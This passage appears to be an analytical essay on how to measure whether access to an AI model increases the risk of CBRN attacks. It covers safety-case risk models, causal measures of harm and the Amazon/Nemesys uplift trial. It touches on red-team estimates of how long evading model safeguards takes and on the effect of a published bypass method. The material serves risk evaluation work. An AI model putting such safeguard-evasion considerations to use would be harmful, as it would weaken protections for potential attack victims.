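| Success with an assistant that has no safeguards, number of requests per day | Expert estimates based on tests of the assistant |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team results, with extrapolation |

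Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they consider it more useful than having no model. They list six assumptions and concede that some are false, but argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that the model overestimates the risk. However, too much caution could burden companies with false alarms.

The model uses a fixed number of attempts. If the assistant encouraged people to try who otherwise would not, and attempts doubled to 20 a year with the same mix, the uplift in the example would rise from 0.056 to 0.132 successes a year. In the model, the assistant also affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out the possibility that it makes a successful attack more destructive. Finally, attempts are independent in the model, but a published method for evading the safeguards would help many attackers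 at once.

Clymer and colleagues address that last possibility with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail. In their example, risk crosses the threshold after three months because attempts take time, so a company that can respond within one month can restrict access before then. The delay would be much shorter for an attack that takes only a few days.

The safety case also assumes, based on expert assessment, that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If trained people gain most from access, a careful estimate for novices could miss most of the added harm.

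A trial can replace some of these judgments. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with models completed the three central tasks, and the true rate could be as high as about 13%. Suppose that ten novices a year attempt an attack, each trying for eight weeks, and that 5% of those who can do the laboratory work would also complete every other step. Models like those in the trial would then add at most about 0.065 successes a year, or one every 15 years. Allowing for sampling error makes this limit about 2.5 times higher than the observed 5.2% would give. A larger trial would reduce that error, but it would not correct the 5% or the ten attempts, which are invented. If both were ten times too low, the limit would be 100 times too low.

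## Which measure should guide a decision on access

Giving everyone access leads to 200 more completed tasks in each population. In Population A it enables 200 people to complete the task, while in Population B it enables 300 and stops 100 who would otherwise have completed it. PS is higher in B, but a company that cares only about how much harm occurs has no reason to treat the two populations differently.

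### When only the total counts

Suppose $N$ people are about to get access and each case of harm does damage $D$ on average. Then

$$\text{expected added harm} = N D\,[P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})]$$

where both rates describe those $N$ people. The bracket is the risk difference, which equals the enabled share minus the prevented share. A trial on the right people estimates it directly, without monotonicity.

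In the population with 20% take-up, access would enable between 140 and 180 of the people who lack it to complete the task. If it enabled 180, it would also prevent 40 others from completing the task, so the net increase is 140 either way. A company that wants to know the net increase therefore does not need a narrower interval for PS.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, give a condition under which a decision does not require knowing individual response types. Treating a person of each type changes value by some amount. If the changes for the two types whose outcome depends on treatment add up to the same amount as the changes for the other two, the outcome rates with and without treatment are enough. For access, this means enabling a harm must be as bad as preventing one is good. The condition also holds if access makes every attack worse by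 a fixed amount, including attacks that would have happened anyway, but the calculation then also needs the damage per attack.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the risk ratio. When the outcome is uncommon, the highest PS consistent with a trial's results is $RR/(RR-1)$ times the lowest. This factor is 1.33 for a risk ratio of 4, but 11 for a risk ratio of 1.1, because a small net increase could result from large effects in opposite directions that mostly cancel.

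The shares of people enabled and prevented still matter to someone who has to assign responsibility, who wants to apply a trial's result to people with a different baseline, or who thinks that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one.

Responsibility is the least controversial of these reasons. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued for decades that causal inference rarely needs potential outcomes, but he and his colleagues accept that questions about the cause of something that has already happened currently require them. In their aspirin example, Ann needs only the two recovery rates to decide whether to take the drug, but she needs PN to find out whether it cured her. Responsibility is therefore a weak reason to use PS.

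When the baseline differs, causal power may be the right quantity to carry over, but the decision can still rest on the rates it predicts. Dawid and Stephen Senn describe a similar practice in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Researchers compare two formulations of a drug in healthy young volunteers and apply the result to frail elderly patients. They expect the ratio of the amounts absorbed to be the same in both groups, though the amounts differ. They then convert the result to a scale that suits the decision.

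That leaves the view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which statisticians have debated mainly in connection with medical treatment.

### A drug with the same average effect on men and women

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it. The rates are the same for men and women, so the average effect is 28 percentage points for both.

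In a later survey, 70% of men and 70% of women choose the drug when free to decide. Among men, 70% survive whether they choose the drug or avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

Among men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, which is 49% of all men. The trial found that 49% would also survive if every man took it. The men who choose the drug already account for all of these survivors, so no man who avoids it would survive with it. But 21% of all men avoid the drug and survive, so taking it would kill them. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, a net gain of 28 percentage points.

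For women, the same reasoning shows that the drug kills nobody. Of all women, 21% avoid it and survive, which matches the 21% who would survive if no woman took it. Another 19% choose it and survive. To reach the 49% survival rate found in the trial, every woman who avoids the drug would have to survive if she took it. The drug therefore saves 28% of women.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation but that a man has a decision to make, because he has a 21% chance of dying from it. A trial alone would not have revealed this difference.

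Mueller and Pearl also argue that individual effects can matter when the average effect is zero. Suppose 10% of patients die with or without a drug that also relieves pain. The drug might affect nobody's survival, or it might save 10% and kill another 10%. They expect everyone to accept the drug in the first case, but patients with little need of pain relief to refuse it in the second. Yet in either case, a patient who knows nothing more has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, so refusal makes sense only if dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

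### More deaths for the sake of doing no harm

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would give the drug to any patient whose chance of survival is higher with it, given what is known about that patient. No other rule that uses the same information produces more survivors.

Suppose the doctors in the example take "first, do no harm" to mean that they should treat only if the share of patients saved is more than three times the share killed. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, which falls short of that ratio, so the doctors withhold it from men. Only 21% of men then survive, compared with 49% if all of them had taken it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

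Sarvet and Stensrud argue more generally that a policy that limits how many patients treatment may kill cannot save more lives than a policy without that limit, and will often save fewer. Nobody can check afterwards whether treatment would have killed a particular patient, so nobody can directly observe whether the policy achieved its aim. They add that doctors already accept treatments with equal average results as equally good, although some patients may do worse on one than on the other. Despite these criticisms, Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach.

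Mueller and Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital for good policy, and likened it to the imaginary numbers that engineers use to solve practical problems. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that Mueller and Pearl unfairly compared counterfactual analysis with average effects, because they used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. Calculating average effects separately for men who want the drug and men who don't reveals the harm without using response types. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among men who want it and lowers it from 70% to 0% among men who don't.

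The table compares the three approaches.

| Rule | Women | Men | Men who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the average effect is positive | Treat all | Treat all | 49% |
| Treat if the drug saves more than three times as many as it kills | Treat all | Treat none | 21% |
| Treat if the average effect is positive among patients with the same preference | Treat all | Treat those who want the drug | 70% |

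Under all three rules, 49% of women survive.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. Whenever trial and survey data show that treatment harms somebody, they also show a harmful average effect either among people who would choose the treatment or among those who would not. But the result covers only whether the data can reveal harm, not how many people are harmed. A decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm still needs that number, or at least a limit on it.

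Both analyses depend on the trial and the survey describing the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite an arthritis drug trial with two nearly identical parts. Patients in the two parts differed noticeably at the start, and results for the same drug differed between the parts.

### Giving extra weight to harm

The disputed rule has a simple form. Let $P(B)$ be the share of people who benefit from a treatment and $P(H)$ the share it harms. A number $\lambda$, called harm aversion, sets how much extra weight harm receives. As Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write it, a doctor should treat if

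$$P(B) > (1+\lambda)\,P(H)$$

Since the average effect is $P(B) - P(H)$, this is the same as requiring the average effect to exceed $\lambda P(H)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives Dawid and Senn's rule, and setting $\lambda = 2$ gives the rule that withholds the drug from men.

According to Watson and Beckers, the rule matches one that Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). An agent following it subtracts a penalty for expected harm from expected utility, and measures harm against a default action, which here is giving no treatment. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also see Mueller and Pearl's rule as a generalisation of the standard one. They point out that the medical debate considers only harm to a single individual, and that harm to groups raises further problems.

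The people harmed by access to an AI model are usually not the people who get access. A patient can accept a risk in return for a possible cure, but the victims of an attack have not agreed to anything, which is a reason to give harm extra weight. A company also seems to deserve little credit when an attack fails only because its model gave bad advice. If it gets no credit at all, only the number of people enabled counts. PS is then the right measure, and Population B is worse than Population A. But bad advice also prevents 100 attacks in Population B, and it makes no difference to the people who would have been harmed why those attacks failed.

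Another problem is that the recommendation can depend on which option is the default. In Population B, suppose that a model's ordinary benefits are worth as much as avoiding 500 harms, and that a harm someone causes counts three times as much as one they prevent. If the default is no access, releasing the model causes 300 harms, which count as 900. It also prevents 100 harms and provides the benefits, which together are worth only 600, so the company should not release it. If the model is already available and access is the default, withdrawing it prevents 300 harms. But it also causes 100, which count as 300, and loses benefits worth 500, so the company should keep the model available. The simple comparison recommends access in both cases, because benefits worth 500 exceed a net increase of 200 harms.

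Someone could defend this difference by arguing that people come to rely on a product. Without such an argument, a measure by which a model is acceptable only once it is on the market seems a poor guide to whether to release it.

### A decision without an exact figure

Critics also object that nobody can know $P(H)$ exactly. Watson and Beckers reply that a decision needs only a limit on it. With an average effect of 28 points and $\lambda = 2$, the rule recommends treatment whenever the drug harms less than 14% of people. Dawid and Senn give an example in which $P(H)$ remains unknown even with survey data, but it is at most 12%, so the rule still recommends treatment.

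Watson and Beckers then change the survey figures to make the decision harder. With the new figures, adding the survey lowers the upper limit on the share of people harmed only from 21% to 16%. They then assume that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, which brings the limit down to 11.5% and settles the decision in favour of treatment. This assumption is weaker than ordinary monotonicity because it allows that someone whose chance of recovery rises from 40% to 60% with treatment could, by luck, recover without it but not with it.

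PS also has a weakness when outcomes depend partly on luck. In Watson and Beckers's approach, if the outcome is partly random and no hidden factor affects it, a person's outcomes with and without access are independent. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of completing a task, with or without access to an AI model. Then 9% of people would complete the task only with access, and another 9% only without it. PS is 0.09/0.90, or 10%, even though access has no effect on anyone's chance of success. If people instead belonged to fixed response types, the same trial results would be compatible with a PS of zero.

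The risk difference is zero under both interpretations. Watson and Beckers suggest setting $\lambda$ based on how much apparent harm an ineffective treatment would produce. That would help a decision-maker who knows how much of the outcome is due to luck, but for most tasks nobody knows this.

### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Companies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities use simpler rules than the ones in the medical debate. A study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights is one of the largest to apply such rules to people's plans for attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part in the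 final sample. (The group sizes in their results add up to 531.)

Participants in the first three domains had some relevant education but no completed degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum education requirement. Each person wrote a plan as an invented attacker, and nobody carried out any part of a plan. In the first three domains, the attacker had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear domain, the attacker was a smuggler with $75,000 who aimed to obtain material and move it across a border.

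There were three groups in each domain:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Planned with internet search | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control | Planned with internet search | Did not take part |
| Treatment | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

The first day lasted six hours and the second four. Comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model shows whether the model helps people make a plan from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether the model helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

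At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts judged the science, and the operational experts judged things like whether the police would stop the attacker. Both groups estimated how likely the whole plan was to succeed. If the experts disagreed widely, another expert rated the plan.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a rating improved by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for testing many ratings, and it appeared in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the scientific side.

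The two comparisons are not equally reliable. The crossover group had four more hours to work on their plans, and no group spent those hours revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The comparison for generative uplift avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but in describing how participants were assigned, they mention only an effort to balance the groups by experience with AI.

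They also set criteria for the model's instructions. In every domain, experts rated at least 10% of the sampled results as equal to or better than expert instruction, and the model gave technical instruction for at least 96% of the plans made with it. The share of results rated this highly ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. All four domains passed these criteria, although only one showed material uplift. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than they would have been with internet search.

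### What the reliability criterion measures

The reliability criterion comes closest to sufficiency. Gupta and colleagues averaged the experts' estimates of technical and operational success for plans made with the model, then compared the lower average with the record of real plots. For nuclear material, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling it.

| Domain | Delivery: estimate | Delivery: threshold | Mass casualties: estimate | Mass casualties: threshold |
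|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% | not rated | none |

The thresholds come from databases of past incidents. Of 387 known chemical plots, for example, 214 (55%) led to the use of a chemical, while only three of 42 radiological plots (7%) led to the use of radioactive material. The radiological domain passed both tests partly because its thresholds were low. Its plans would have failed the chemical threshold for delivery, and the chemical plans would have passed both radiological thresholds. A domain where attackers have usually failed thus gets a lower threshold. That may be sensible for detecting a change from the past, but it makes the results hard to compare across domains.

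The probability of success with access equals PS only if nobody would succeed without access, and the reliability criterion does not exclude people who would. If plans had a 20% chance of success without the model and 23% with it, the radiological result would still pass the criterion, even though PS could be as low as 4%.

The criterion for material uplift makes that comparison by taking a difference. On a probability scale, a rise from 0% to 10% and a rise from 80% to 90% both count as 10 points, although the lowest possible PS is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. A rise from 0.1% to 5% would not count as material uplift, even though it is a fiftyfold increase and would mean many more attacks if many people tried.

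Nobody can convert the study's ratings into PS, because no participant either succeeded or failed. An average rise of one point in a plan's accuracy score does not show how many plans went from unworkable to workable. The estimated chances of success would give an expected success rate if the experts were right, but for mass casualties from the biological plans, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. Any PS calculated from these estimates would depend mainly on which experts one believed.

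Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are projections. The results also come from an earlier version of the model than the one users received. Amazon added training examples and updated its content filters in response to the radiological finding, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

### What developers' thresholds ask for

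Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies state what capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Gupta and colleagues compare the wording of several, in versions dating from 2023 to 2026. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

The versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta concern an increase. Anthropic's refers to significant help for people with a background such as undergraduate study, Google DeepMind's compares the result with a baseline, and Meta's refers to a "level of uplift" over textbooks, the internet and existing AI. OpenAI's 2025 version concerns help for novices across the stages of an attack, from the idea to the release. None of the four has a criterion for how reliably someone with the model would succeed in making and using a CBRN weapon.

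Only Amazon's framework explicitly requires both that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with the model and that the model increases capability over public tools. The first requirement is close to sufficiency, and the second excludes people who could have done the same without the model.

An increase over a baseline can come from a capability that is necessary but rarely sufficient, or usually sufficient but rarely necessary. A framework that requires only a significant increase does not specify which of these should count.

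The baseline is also often unclear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises capability thresholds for not specifying whether the people in the comparison may use AI. If they may use last year's models, each new release could add only a little, so no single release would cross a threshold even if the total increase over several years were large.

How companies report results adds to the difficulty. Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier studies lists uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two Anthropic models from 2025, based on eight to ten people per condition. Nobody can calculate PS from these ratios, or from the 4.16 in the study of computer-based biology tasks, without knowing the baseline, and a threshold stated as a ratio would omit the baseline too.

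### Who gets access

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more than modest expertise, arguing that experts can already plan such attacks and would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is doubtful because expertise would also raise the scores of people without the model. Including experts would increase the difference only if they gained more from the model than novices did, and in that case excluding them would hide a real danger.

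Anthropic describes such a danger in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company writes that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A study limited to novices with a few thousand dollars could not have tested the claim about well-resourced actors.

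Suppose a model adds one successful attack per 100 million novices who get access, and a million novices get it. It also raises the chance of success by two percentage points for each of 50 well-resourced groups that intend an attack. The expected number of added attacks is 0.01 from the novices and 1 from the groups. If nobody would succeed without the model, the probability of sufficiency is 2% for the groups but only about one in a million for everyone combined. A company could remove 99% of the added harm by keeping out the 50 groups, if it could identify them. But those groups would also have the most money and skill to get past its checks.
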